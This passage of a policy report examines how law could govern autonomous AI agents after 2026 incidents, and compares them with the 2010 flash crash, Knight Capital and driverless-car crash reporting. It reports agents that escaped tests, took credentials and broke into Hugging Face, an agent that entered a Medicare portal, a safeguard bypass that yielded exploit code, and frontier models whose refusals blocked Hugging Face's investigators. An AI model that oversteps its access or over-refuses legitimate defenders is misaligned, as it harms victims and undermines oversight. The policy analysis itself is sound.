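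Autonomy has more practical effect in Annex XIII, which lists what the European Commission considers when deciding whether a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk and so falls under the strictest duties for such models. The list includes computing power, the number of users, the model's level of autonomy and the tools it can use. Computing power usually decides the outcome, because the act presumes systemic risk in models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. But the Commission can also use the annex to designate a model below that threshold, so European law can already impose these duties on a model because of what it can do by itself.

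Developers of these models must report "serious incidents". The act defines a serious incident as one that leads, directly or indirectly, to any of the following:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The first two didn't happen at Hugging Face. The third might have, because data protection is a fundamental right in the EU and the agents took users' credentials. However, the agents are known to have accessed very little customer content. It is doubtful that copying private code counts as serious harm to property.

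OpenAI has also signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models. Its signatories agree to report serious cybersecurity breaches, including cyberattacks, within five days. This is a much better fit, so the case for reporting to the EU is stronger than the case for reporting to California.

But the act largely exempts research and testing on models that aren't yet on the market. Nearly all the agents in the attack ran on the research model, which OpenAI never sold, and only a few ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was on sale. OpenAI's duty to report one of the year's most serious AI incidents may therefore have depended on the few agents running on Sol, which did less of the damage.

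### How well autonomy would work as a trigger

Legislators often base oversight on the computing power used to train a model, and they have good reasons. It is a single number, a developer knows it before releasing the model, and an auditor can check it. But it is a poor guide to the harm an agent might do. The same model, trained with the same computing power, can run a chatbot that only answers questions or an agent that can delete a company's database.

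A trigger based on computing power also regulates the model's developer, who may not have made the important decision. At PocketOS, Anthropic trained the model, another company built the coding tool, and the customer's token gave the agent its power over the data. Of these three parties, SB 53 places duties only on the model's developer.

Autonomy follows the risk more closely but is harder to turn into law, because there is no agreed way to measure it. METR's time horizon and Feng and colleagues' test for autonomy certificates both measure ability instead. A company could also lower its product's official autonomy level by adding an approval button that users click without reading.

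A product's level of autonomy can also change quickly. Users of Claude Code can turn approvals on or off, so the same product can run at several levels of autonomy at the same time. A developer can also release an assistant that asks for approval before every step, then remove that step in an update a month later. The FRONTIER Act would partly address this by requiring a new public report when a developer makes a "substantial modification". That can include adding a feature, if the change is significant enough to call for a fresh assessment of catastrophic risk. The act has no equivalent requirement for when a customer changes the settings.

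A law can mostly avoid these difficulties by classifying events instead of classifying systems in advance. Nobody can say precisely how autonomous OpenAI's research model was, but everybody agrees that no person chose or approved the attack on Hugging Face. SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act already take this easier approach when they refer to a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. Some events will still be hard to classify. In the espionage campaign that Anthropic uncovered in 2025, people approved each major step but spent only a few minutes on the work, and a court might struggle to decide whether that was meaningful oversight.

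Lawmakers could sensibly use computing power or revenue to decide which companies must report, and autonomy to help decide what they must report. This would leave out small companies that build powerful agents on other people's models, so it wouldn't be enough on its own. But it would avoid the measurement problem and require only modest changes to existing laws. California's legislature, for example, could drop the requirement that somebody be hurt before a loss of control counts.

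Singapore's framework avoids the problem because it is voluntary. It advises organisations to consider an agent's autonomy together with its access to data and tools and its ability to take irreversible actions, and to limit all of these before deploying it. Organisations should also decide which steps a person must approve, such as irreversible ones. The framework warns that people who supervise a usually reliable system may come to trust it too much. Rough judgments of autonomy are good enough because no fine depends on whether an agent is at level 3 or level 4. But a voluntary framework also gives no legal remedy to the owner of a server that somebody else's agent breaks into.

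### Why liability may need no such trigger

Regulators have to decide in advance which systems to watch, but liability law needs no threshold for computing power or autonomy because courts can decide who should pay after something has gone wrong.

*AI Rogue Agents Raise Liability Questions for Tech Companies* (Keith, 2026) reports how Aaron Rieke, a former Federal Trade Commission official, explained negligence liability to a panel in Washington. "The lawyers aren't coming for the model; they're coming for your company," he said. Someone who sues for negligence must usually show that the company owed a duty of care, failed to take reasonable precautions, and thereby caused an injury the law recognises, all of which concern the company's conduct.

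In *Congress Should Pass AI Law to Reassure the Public*, Schonander and MacCarthy (2026) note that courts are already hearing defamation and wrongful death claims against AI companies. Section 230, the American law that generally protects websites from liability for what their users post, probably doesn't cover text that a company's own model produces. Schonander and MacCarthy would still like Congress to confirm that AI companies are responsible for their products.

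Hugging Face would have a fairly good negligence claim against OpenAI. OpenAI knew its agents had escaped before, and it restarted the tests within days of finding that the agents had taken over a service. The weakest part of the claim would probably be the injury, because American courts are often reluctant to award negligence damages for financial losses, such as staff time or lost business, when nobody was hurt and no property was damaged. The car rental firms that lost their bookings at PocketOS would have the same difficulty if they sued the agent's makers, with whom they had no contract.

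Product liability can be easier for victims because they don't always have to prove carelessness if they can show that a product was defective. Senator Josh Hawley favors this approach. "At the end of the day, they're a product," he said of agents, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). But courts haven't settled whether software counts as a product. The AI LEAD Act, which Hawley introduced with Dick Durbin in 2025, would settle the question by classifying AI systems as products, according to the Office of Sen. Josh Hawley's *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*. Even then, Hugging Face might have trouble bringing a claim, because most of the agents that attacked it ran on a model nobody could buy.

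Criminal law has a different gap. The main federal statute against hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, was written for people, and prosecutors generally have to prove intent. OpenAI didn't intend to break into Hugging Face, and the law doesn't recognise intentions in an AI agent. Paul Ohm, the Georgetown law professor who testified at the Senate hearing in September, said that the need to prove intent could limit the use of such laws. He urged Congress to adopt strict liability, which would make developers pay for the damage even if they had been careful.

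Hawley's newer bill, the AI Agent Accountability Act, which he and Chris Murphy announced on 1 October, doesn't go that far. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, it has separate tests for operators and developers. Operators would be liable under the hacking statute if they knowingly ran an agent that recklessly caused damage or loss. Developers would be criminally and civilly liable if they knew or had reason to know that an agent could hack and didn't put reasonable safeguards in place.

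The test for operators seems to ask whether the agent was reckless, which is slightly puzzling. Hawley's own account is clearer. MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* quotes an op-ed in which he says users should be liable "when they deploy the agents in a reckless way", which a court can judge in the usual manner.

The test for developers would fit the July break-in well. OpenAI could hardly deny knowing that its agents could hack, since it was measuring how well they did it. The case would then depend on whether its safeguards were reasonable, which commentators have argued about since. A test based on knowledge could reward companies that avoid finding out what their agents can do. The words "had reason to know" reduce that risk, but a company that runs careful tests would still create more records that prosecutors could use against it.

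Participants in the panel Keith describes warned against assuming that a developer had criminal intent just because its agent did something unlawful. They also thought liability would be hard to establish when several parties had modified an open model, or when a user told the agent to do something wrong.

Contracts can move the cost again. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) reports that one of the biggest AI providers now makes business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes. This may be fair to a large company with its own lawyers, but a small firm like PocketOS can't negotiate the terms and may not be able to pay for the harm an agent does to the firm's customers. Such a term normally can't stop someone who never signed the contract from suing the provider.

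A very large loss raises a similar problem, because even a rich company may be unable to pay for it. The panel discussed compulsory insurance modelled on the Price-Anderson Act, which governs liability for American nuclear accidents. Insurers would struggle to set a price, partly because different companies' systems may share a weakness and fail together.

Victims can't sue over an intrusion they don't know about, and most of the organisations that agents entered in 2026 didn't notice. Liability would therefore work much better if companies also had to notify victims. A simple rule could require a company whose system gets into somebody else's computer without permission to tell the owner, whatever the model's size and whether or not a person approved the act.

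## The case for restraint and the costs of over-reaction

Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, argued for restraint in two television interviews on 13 September 2026, after members of Congress urged him to cancel the coming recess and pass a law on AI safety. He told CNN that he wanted to "resist Congress jumping in and imposing some sort of emergency moratorium". He also told NBC that he would recall the House for a vote "if we had a solution" (Phifer, 2026, *Johnson calls for AI solutions but says Congress won't take the lead*).

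Johnson accepts that AI needs guardrails and doesn't rule out regulation by Congress, but he says the AI companies can't agree on what the guardrails should be and Congress understands the technology less well than they do. A hurried law would therefore probably be a bad one, and he thinks a bad one would do great harm. The Straits Times' *Alarm over AI grows as a divided US Congress struggles to act* quotes him as saying that if Congress held an emergency session to regulate AI, "we will lose the race to China". He also pointed out that, in the meantime, the companies can halt their own work at any time.

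He had wanted some kind of federal law for months. In a March speech described in Fox News' *Johnson says US will win AI race*, he asked for a single national framework in place of a patchwork of state rules. He warned the government to resist "the siren song of control" and complained that constant policy shifts confuse the market.

President Trump has less interest in guardrails of any kind. According to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*, he said in September that "whoever wins AI wins" and that AI would do more good than bad. The Executive Office of the President's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an order he signed on 2 June, attributes America's lead partly to its refusal to burden the industry with regulation. The order asks companies for a month's access to advanced models before release. An earlier draft asked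 for 90 days, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026).

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor offer a more detailed argument in *AI as Normal Technology*, published in 2025, before the agent incidents. They expect AI to change society over decades, because organisations are slow to adopt new technology even when it works. That leaves time to adapt, so they see no need for drastic intervention. They want governments to build resilience, meaning the ability to absorb harm and recover from it. They oppose attempts to restrict powerful AI to a few companies, because that would concentrate power and leave everyone exposed if one of them failed.

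The argument about slow adoption doesn't apply to the break-in at Hugging Face, because the main model had no customers. The argument about resilience is much stronger, since Hugging Face's own detection ended the agents' access and a sceptical software maintainer stopped the worst of the actions in the British government's test.

### The race with China

Johnson's argument about China assumes that regulation would delay American AI development and that the American lead is small enough for a delay to matter. Whether regulation would cause a delay depends on the bill. Senator Bernie Sanders's proposal to pause advanced development would cause one. The FRONTIER Act's reports and audits would take up lawyers' and engineers' time, but the act would stop a training run only if a catastrophe was imminent.

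This argument is also in tension with the alternative Johnson prefers. He wants companies to take the lead on safety and notes that they can stop whenever they like. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, similarly told the companies to slow down if they wanted to and "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". But a three-month pause gives China the same three months whether a company chooses it or Congress orders it. The China argument therefore applies to any slowdown, whoever decides on it, and has little force against a law that doesn't slow development.

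Scott Kupor, a vice chair of Trump's AI task force, makes the argument more consistently. In MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*, he says that if America slowed down, its adversaries would carry on. He would rather have companies test their products before release, hire outside auditors and face existing product-liability laws. He also wants the government to be able to check their work. He therefore opposes slowing development but supports a fair amount of oversight.

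China has remained competitive in AI while regulating it. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public have had to follow national rules, which require security assessments for influential services. Many of those rules control what people can read, so they are no model for American law. But China's experience makes it hard to believe that every binding American rule would give China the lead.

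### The American models that refused to help Hugging Face

The clearest evidence that safety measures can do harm comes from the break-in. *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence* (Sherman, 2026) describes how Hugging Face's staff first tried to analyse the attack with frontier models hosted by other companies. They had to submit the real attack commands and malicious code, and the models' safeguards blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone launching one.

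Hugging Face turned instead to GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Hugging Face complained that the attacker "was bound by no usage policy" while its own investigators were. This was true. OpenAI had switched off its classifiers for the test, so the safeguards hindered only the victim.

The companies chose those safeguards voluntarily, so the episode isn't direct evidence about regulation, but it does suggest how a law could make things worse. If Congress made developers liable when their models help with hacking, a developer that wrongly refused a defender would lose a little goodwill, while one that wrongly helped an attacker might face a lawsuit. The safest course would be to refuse more often. The bill from Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy, which would punish developers that lack reasonable safeguards against hacking, could have this effect unless courts also consider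 the harm done by excessive refusals.

Sherman draws a different lesson. He accepts that Chinese models may contain hidden weaknesses and that China uses AI in ways that threaten the United States. But he argues that if Washington had banned Chinese models, Hugging Face would have had to rely on the American models that had just refused to help. He wants policymakers to test whether American models help people defend a network, and to consult working security staff when they design the tests.

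The episode is a good reason to write exceptions for defenders into any rule on dangerous requests, and to set them up in advance. A company that discovers an intruder can't wait a week to be vetted. Anthropic already gives selected companies early access to its strongest hacking models so that they can improve their defences. It is unclear how much difference the refusals made in July, because Sherman doesn't estimate how much delay they caused, and Hugging Face did manage to cut the agents off.

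### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

The American government had already intervened in a hurry a month before the break-in. On 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to restrict two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. News Anyway's *Anthropic Fable 5 Export Controls Lifted After White House Talks* (2026) reports that the order, signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, required an export licence before any foreign person could use either model, even inside the United States.

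A report from Amazon prompted the order. Its researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards by asking the model to identify weaknesses in software, and in one case the model wrote code showing how to exploit a weakness. The order took effect immediately. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models worldwide, according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Redeploys Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5*. The government restored some American organisations' access to Mythos 5 on 26 June. It lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and Anthropic began restoring Fable 5 the next day.

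Anthropic says the danger was slight. In its own tests, weaker models found the same weaknesses, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. If that is right, the order took the ability to find them away from Anthropic's customers and left it available to nearly everyone else. The suspension led to a new classifier, which Anthropic says blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases, but Anthropic could probably have built it without taking every user offline.

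The harm from the shutdown is harder to establish. NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026) calls it "commercially costly" but gives no figure, and cites critics who said that Chinese developers had gained valuable time. That is plausible for customers who switched to another model. Whether Anthropic's research fell 18 days behind is less clear, because the order restricted who could use the models but didn't forbid training new ones, although Anthropic's foreign employees lost access too. The effects also spread to OpenAI, which limited the launch of its GPT-5.6 models to "a small group of trusted partners" after a similar government request.

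Based on the public evidence, the order looks like an over-reaction, but most of that evidence comes from Anthropic, and the government may have known things it didn't publish. The case may also be unusual, because the administration was already fighting Anthropic in court over the Pentagon's decision to label the company a supply chain risk.

Officials ordered the suspension because they worried that people would misuse the models, not because an agent had acted on its own. The case is still relevant because an administration that opposes burdensome regulation needed no new law to take a product off the market overnight. It used existing export powers, less than three months after Johnson had complained about sudden shifts in policy. Without a statute that specifies what evidence officials need and how a company can appeal, officials can still intervene, and they may do so more erratically.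 Johnson is right that haste is dangerous, but a carefully written law could make hasty decisions less likely.

### What data protection law did to small companies

Opponents of regulation often say that it protects large companies, because they can afford the lawyers. The best evidence on this comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European privacy law that took effect in May 2018. No comparable study of frontier AI laws exists yet, because even the oldest are so new.

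Rebecca Janssen and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, followed 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. They found that GDPR drove out about a third of the available apps, and that the arrival of new ones fell by half in the following quarters. Because nobody can tell beforehand which new apps will succeed, halving the number that arrive means losing some good ones, though many of the apps that disappear are no great loss. Their model of the market puts the long-run loss to consumers at about a third of the benefit they got from apps, without counting what people gained in privacy.

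Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg (2023), in *Privacy and Market Concentration*, tracked the outside services that more than 27,000 popular websites used for things such as advertising and visitor statistics. In the week after enforcement of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) began, the sites used 15% fewer of these services for European visitors, and they tended to keep the largest suppliers. Market concentration rose by 17%, and companies belonging to Google and Facebook gained share. Most of this had faded by the end of 2018, except in advertising, which regulators were watching most closely.

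Anyone drafting an AI law should take these serious effects into account. But the GDPR applied to almost any business that handled Europeans' personal data, even a student with a weather app, whereas the frontier AI laws apply only to the few companies that train the largest models. A start-up that builds on one of those models may still pay part of the developer's costs through higher prices. A law that covered everyone who deploys an agent would be much closer to the GDPR, and the app study would be a better guide to its effects.

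Voluntary arrangements can also favour large companies. In early August the government introduced a voluntary pre-release security review for advanced models. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, reports that smaller AI laboratories were unhappy because the rules weren't public. A published law at least lets small companies read the same rules as their larger rivals.

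### Rules for the last incident, and harms already here

If Congress had written a law in mid-September, it would have based it mainly on the July break-in, which happened during a hacking test. The Medicare intrusion, by an agent doing ordinary research, became public only on 24 September. Another case, which involved no reported hacking, became public in October. Anthropic's agents had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website during testing between May and August, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026), citing the *New York Times*. Strict rules for hacking tests would have covered neither the Medicare intrusion nor the visa applications.

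This is good evidence for waiting to write detailed technical rules, such as how to build a sandbox, but it gives little reason to delay requiring incident reports, because a reporting duty doesn't depend on guessing what the next incident will look like. Congress knew so little in September partly because nobody had to tell it about the Medicare intrusion when OpenAI found it in August. If lawmakers need to learn more before they act, requiring incident reports is one of the quicker ways to do it.

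Some critics also worry that talk of runaway agents distracts from harms AI is already causing, such as fraud, or chatbots that encourage vulnerable people to hurt themselves. This could happen, because legislative time is limited, but there isn't much sign of it yet. So far there has been one subcommittee hearing and no new law, which can't have taken much time from other issues. The legislative framework Trump released in March included protections for children who use AI.

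### Companies that ask for a slower pace

The case for regulatory restraint is harder to make because the industry disagrees with it. On 9 September, according to Reuters, OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules. Three days later, Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay calling for slower development and more safety measures. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI said within hours that they agreed.

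Sacks replied that the companies should simply go ahead and slow down. Nothing stops a company from pausing, but one company's pause achieves little if its rivals carry on. If Anthropic stopped training for six months and OpenAI didn't, Anthropic would lose customers, and the most capable model would arrive at about the same time from a different company. A pause is much more useful if the companies take it together. But American antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors, and a joint decision to hold back products could well break it, so the companies may need permission to pause together. CBS News mentions a proposal in Congress to waive antitrust law so that companies can coordinate on safety standards.

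They also have selfish reasons to want rules. A national law could replace the stricter parts of state laws, and large companies can bear costs that might deter a newcomer. OpenAI's position seems to have changed. In June, when it limited the launch of GPT-5.6, it warned that such oversight "should not become the long-term default". Less than three months later, it called for mandatory rules. The two positions are compatible if OpenAI mainly objects to officials deciding case by case and prefers rules published in advance, which it may also hope to help write.

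Several of the people who understand the matter best have asked the government to step in, which weakens Johnson's claim that Congress should leave it to them. He is right that they disagree about the details. But if that makes it hard to write a good law, it must also make it hard for their companies to agree on good voluntary standards.

### The White House accord of 29 September

The administration's alternative to legislation is a one-page agreement called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the president's preferred term for AI). Trump signed it on 29 September with six technology executives: Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. The heads of Microsoft and the chip maker AMD attended but didn't sign, and neither did Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, according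 to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

The accord has four layers of control. On 3 December, members of Trump's AI task force met the signatories and agreed on dates for these layers. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists the dates.

| Layer | What each company agreed to do | Date agreed in December |
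|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor its models' abilities and behaviour, and make sure they don't get into other systems in unintended ways | Announce a process by 31 December 2026; have minimum standards by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and fix any problems | Form the team by 31 December 2026 |
| Outside auditor | Have an independent assessor check the controls | Hire one by 31 December 2026 |
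| Board committee | Oversee the controls and receive the teams' and auditors' reports | "Aim to" meet by 31 January 2027 |

The summer's incidents clearly influenced the accord. It requires companies to ensure that their models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ..." (as quoted in The Western Journal, *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, 2026). This covers more than some of the bills in Congress do, because it has no exception for tests, unlike the AI Kill Switch Act, and applies to monitoring during training, when the Medicare intrusion began. An internal team with a duty to fix problems might also have asked in early July why OpenAI's agents were messaging each other.

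But the accord is voluntary and not legally binding, though Trump called it "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarises its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." *Trump, Johnson preview a new AI self-policing pact* (Gold and Talcott, 2026) raised questions about enforcement before the White House had released the text.

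Although the accord sets no penalties, the Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive their customers, so a company that publicly promised an audit and never held one might face a claim. Such a claim would be hard to win because the promises are vague. The accord names no common auditor and no method of testing, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out. So each company can choose who inspects it and, to a large extent, what the inspector looks for. The December meeting didn't settle this either. According to IT之家's *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026), a Chinese report on the meeting, the companies still lacked a full definition of the "critical areas" that their controls must cover.

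None of the four layers requires a company to tell the government, the public or a victim about an incident. The auditor reports to the company's own board. If the accord had been in force in June, OpenAI could have complied with every part of it and still taken weeks to tell Australia about the Medicare portal.

Defenders of the accord can fairly reply that it is already in place. The six companies had agreed deadlines about nine weeks after signing, while none of the federal bills on frontier models or agents had become law. The text also says that it may later "make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". A trial run could show which controls work before Congress makes them compulsory, provided that somebody outside the companies sees the results.

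Trump's task force may go further than the accord. He created it on 4 October under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and gave it 120 days to report. After its first official meeting on 15 October, it commissioned a study of AI risk from the president's science advisers (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). The study will cover cybersecurity, biological threats, and the control and accountability of models. According to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, the task force will examine the consequences of excessive regulation, but also whether the law should require AI laboratories to notify the government of security breaches and hacking incidents.

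Two Democrats with bills of their own criticized the task force. Lori Trahan said it had no lasting strategy backed by Congress's authority, and Josh Gottheimer asked whether it was a public relations exercise. But the two sides are closer on incident reporting than they sound. Clayton said on 17 October that Americans want to know "the government is the cop on the beat", and he cited the visa applications as a reason to consider making incident reports compulsory. He also rejected the idea that an agent's autonomy excuses the company that built it. If the task force recommends compulsory reports in February, the administration will be proposing one of the main duties in Trahan's bill.

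## How regulators treated automated trading and driverless cars

Hardly any rules for AI agents exist yet, so arguments about what such rules would cost rely heavily on guesswork. Trading software and driverless cars provide better evidence. Both act faster than a person could approve each step, both have done serious damage, and American regulators have responded to both, though not always well.

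### The crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices fell by 5% or 6% within minutes and recovered almost as quickly. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates share trading, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures, published the official account, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) carries an edited summary of it.

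Prices were already falling that day because of the Greek debt crisis. At 2:32 p.m., a mutual fund company started selling 75,000 E-Minis, futures contracts that follow the S&P 500 index of large American companies. The contracts were worth about $4.1 billion. A person chose the software and its settings, but the software placed each order. Its target was to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

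That setting assumed that heavy trading meant plenty of buyers, which turned out to be wrong:

1. High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, probably bought the first contracts. At 2:41 they began selling them again.
2. Their selling added to the trading volume, so the fund's software sold faster, although few new buyers had arrived.
3. By 2:45 the high-frequency traders were mostly passing contracts to one another. In 14 seconds they traded more than 27,000 but bought only about 200 more than they sold.
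4. Standing offers to buy E-Minis had been worth nearly $6 billion that morning. They were now worth about $58 million, and the price dropped another 1.7% in 15 seconds.
5. At 2:45:28, the Chicago exchange that runs E-Mini trading automatically paused it for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and then began to rise.

The same company had once taken more than five hours to sell 75,000 contracts, partly by hand, but this time it took 20 minutes. In Senate testimony for CME Group, which owns the exchange, Duffy (2010) said the price fell 12.75 points in about half a second just before the pause. That was too fast for any person to have decided to stop trading.

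The pause helped the futures market, but pauses in trading firms' own systems made things worse for shares. Many firms had set their systems to stop when prices moved too far, and these stopped at about the same time. Staff then had to decide whether it was safe to restart. Many firms cut back their offers to trade or withdrew altogether. With no real buyers or sellers left for some shares, orders went through at placeholder prices as low as a penny or as high as $100,000. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades at prices at least 60% away from those a few minutes earlier.

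The cause remained in dispute for years. CME Group (2010) defended the fund's sales as ordinary hedging and said its controls had worked as designed. CME had an obvious interest in saying so, although the regulators agreed about the five-second pause. In 2015, American prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, with contributing to the crash by placing large orders he meant to cancel, and he pleaded guilty to related charges the next year. But trading halts didn't require anyone to settle who was to blame, and the SEC had approved the first new ones on 10 June 2010, five weeks after the crash.

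### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

In November 2010 the SEC also adopted Rule 15c3-5, which requires brokers to check orders before they reach an exchange. Their controls must block orders that would exceed a preset credit or capital limit, or that look mistaken or duplicated. Each broker's chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply with the rule.

The rule had been fully in force for eight months when Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of American share trading, lost more than $460 million in one morning. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes what went wrong.

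Knight was installing new code on the eight servers that sent its orders to exchanges. A technician missed one server, and nobody checked the work. The new code reused a switch that had once activated a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. On 1 August 2012, customer orders reaching the missed server therefore switched Power Peg back on. The function had originally counted the shares it bought or sold and stopped when an order was complete, but Knight had moved the counter in 2005 without retesting Power Peg, so it could no longer detect when an order was complete.

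In about 45 minutes, the faulty code turned 212 customer orders into over 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight's systems had sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error before the market opened, but the emails weren't designed as alerts and staff didn't act on them. Later, while trying to fix the problem, Knight removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which activated Power Peg on those servers too.

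The unwanted shares began accumulating in an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight hadn't connected the limit to a system that could stop orders. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it hadn't meant to buy and had sold another $3.15 billion short. Losses grew while staff tried to diagnose the fault. A working limit would have stopped the orders without anyone having to understand what had gone wrong.

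Knight had assessed itself against the rule and concluded that it complied. It mostly listed its existing controls and confirmed that they worked, but did not consider what would happen if the order router failed. Knight had also been warned in October 2011, when it lost nearly $7.5 million because staff accidentally used test data in live trading. It fixed that problem without considering whether other systems could send mistaken orders. OpenAI made a similar mistake in July 2026, when it repaired its package service and restarted its tests.

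Knight paid $12 million to settle the first case under the rule, according to the SEC (2013). That was less than 3% of what the accident had cost it, so the fine probably gave it little extra reason to be careful. The case shows that a rule is weak if companies can convince themselves they comply by making a list. It doesn't show how well the rule worked elsewhere, because orders blocked by controls rarely become news. But the SEC could bring its case without proving that Knight intended any harm or deciding how autonomous its software was.

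### How the trading halts performed

The first halts after the 2010 crash paused a share for five minutes if its price had moved 10% in the previous five. This meant that some bad trades had to happen before the pause began. In April 2013 the exchanges began replacing these halts with a system called limit up-limit down. With *R* for a share's average price over the previous five minutes and *p* for a fixed percentage, trades can take place only at a price *P* for which

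$$R(1-p)\le P\le R(1+p)$$

If *R* is $50 and *p* is 5%, nobody can trade the share below $47.50 or above $52.50. When the market gets stuck at one of these limits, traders have 15 seconds to clear the orders there. If they don't, the exchange that lists the share pauses trading for five minutes.

The exchanges' figures, in a notice from the SEC (2018), are encouraging. When a share hit a limit, trading paused in only about 4% of cases, and 63% of cases cleared within a second. Cases in which exchanges had to cancel six or more trades in the same share on one day fell from about 36 a month to 13. SEC economists also found that the worst sudden price reversals became smaller, although some of their results depended on the method. The SEC's *Order Approving the Eighteenth Amendment to the National Market System Plan* (2019) mentions a less favourable analysis, which found more pauses and more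 cancelled trades in one large group of securities than under the older halts. The SEC replied that this analysis covered a period before the exchanges corrected a fault in how they set the day's first reference price.

That fault had been causing many unnecessary pauses. When a share didn't trade at the opening, the exchanges had used the midpoint between the best offers to buy and sell, which could be far from any sensible price. In July 2016 they switched to the previous day's closing price, and the average number of pauses fell from 64.4 a day to 9.2. Calmer markets may explain part of the fall, since the earlier figures include the turbulent start of 2016.

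The clearest evidence of excessive halts comes from 24 August 2015, when share prices fell sharply at the opening and the system halted trading 1,278 times. InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* reports that 1,058 of the halts were in 327 exchange-traded products, mostly funds that investors can buy and sell like shares. 80% of such products had no halts. The 257 securities halted more than once accounted for 1,064 of the total, or about four halts each.

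Traders price these funds by the shares the funds hold. But at 9:35, five minutes after the opening, trading had begun in only 38% of the S&P 500 companies listed on the New York Stock Exchange, according to the SEC staff note reproduced in Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility*. Some funds' prices fell a long way while traders couldn't see what the funds were worth. The late openings can't fully explain the price swings, because a fund that tracks Nasdaq shares also swung wildly though those shares had opened on time.

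Meanwhile, trading across the whole market would have halted if the S&P 500 had fallen by 7%, but the published index, which still used Friday's prices for shares that hadn't opened, fell by only 5.2%. The largest fund that tracks the index was trading at current prices and fell by 7.8%. Late openings were therefore part of the reason the automatic rules repeatedly halted some funds but not the market as a whole.

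The fund industry's trade body, ICI, blamed flaws in the trading rules rather than the design of the funds. It had an interest in that conclusion, but leaders of two exchanges agreed, and the exchanges changed the rules. Since November 2017, other exchanges have had to wait after a halt until the exchange that lists a share reopens trading in it, and the range of permitted reopening prices widens gradually until buyers and sellers can agree.

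The halts that morning show that a safeguard needs adjustment after it meets real conditions. The SEC had approved limit up-limit down as an experiment and made it permanent only in 2019, with regular public reports on how it was working. It knew that the limits could be too wide to stop bad trades or so narrow that they stopped useful ones. None of this shows that the halts were an over-reaction, because nobody has weighed the harm done that morning against the bad trades the system prevented in other years.

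### The levels of driving automation

SAE International, an engineering body, sorts driving automation into six levels according to what the car does and what it leaves to a person.

| Level | What the car does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gives warnings or brief emergency help | Drives |
| 1 | Steers or controls its speed | Does the rest of the driving |
| 2 | Steers and controls its speed | Watches the road all the time |
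| 3 | Drives itself in some conditions | Takes over when the car asks |
| 4 | Drives itself in some conditions and deals with its own failures there | Nothing, within those conditions |
| 5 | Drives itself wherever a person could | Nothing |

These levels have had legal force, unlike the scale of autonomy for AI agents. On 29 June 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, ordered 108 companies to report certain crashes, according to Inside Global Tech's *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Automated Vehicle Crash Reporting* (2021). The agency used its existing power to demand information, so Congress didn't need to pass a law.

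The level of automation determined which crashes a company had to report. At level 2, the order covered only serious crashes, such as those that killed someone or set off an airbag. At level 3 and above, any injury or property damage was enough, according to Buchalter's *NHTSAs Reporting Requirements re ADAS ADS Technologies* (2023). The automated system counted as being in use if it had been on at any point in the 30 seconds before the crash, so a company could not avoid reporting by having the car hand control back a second before impact.

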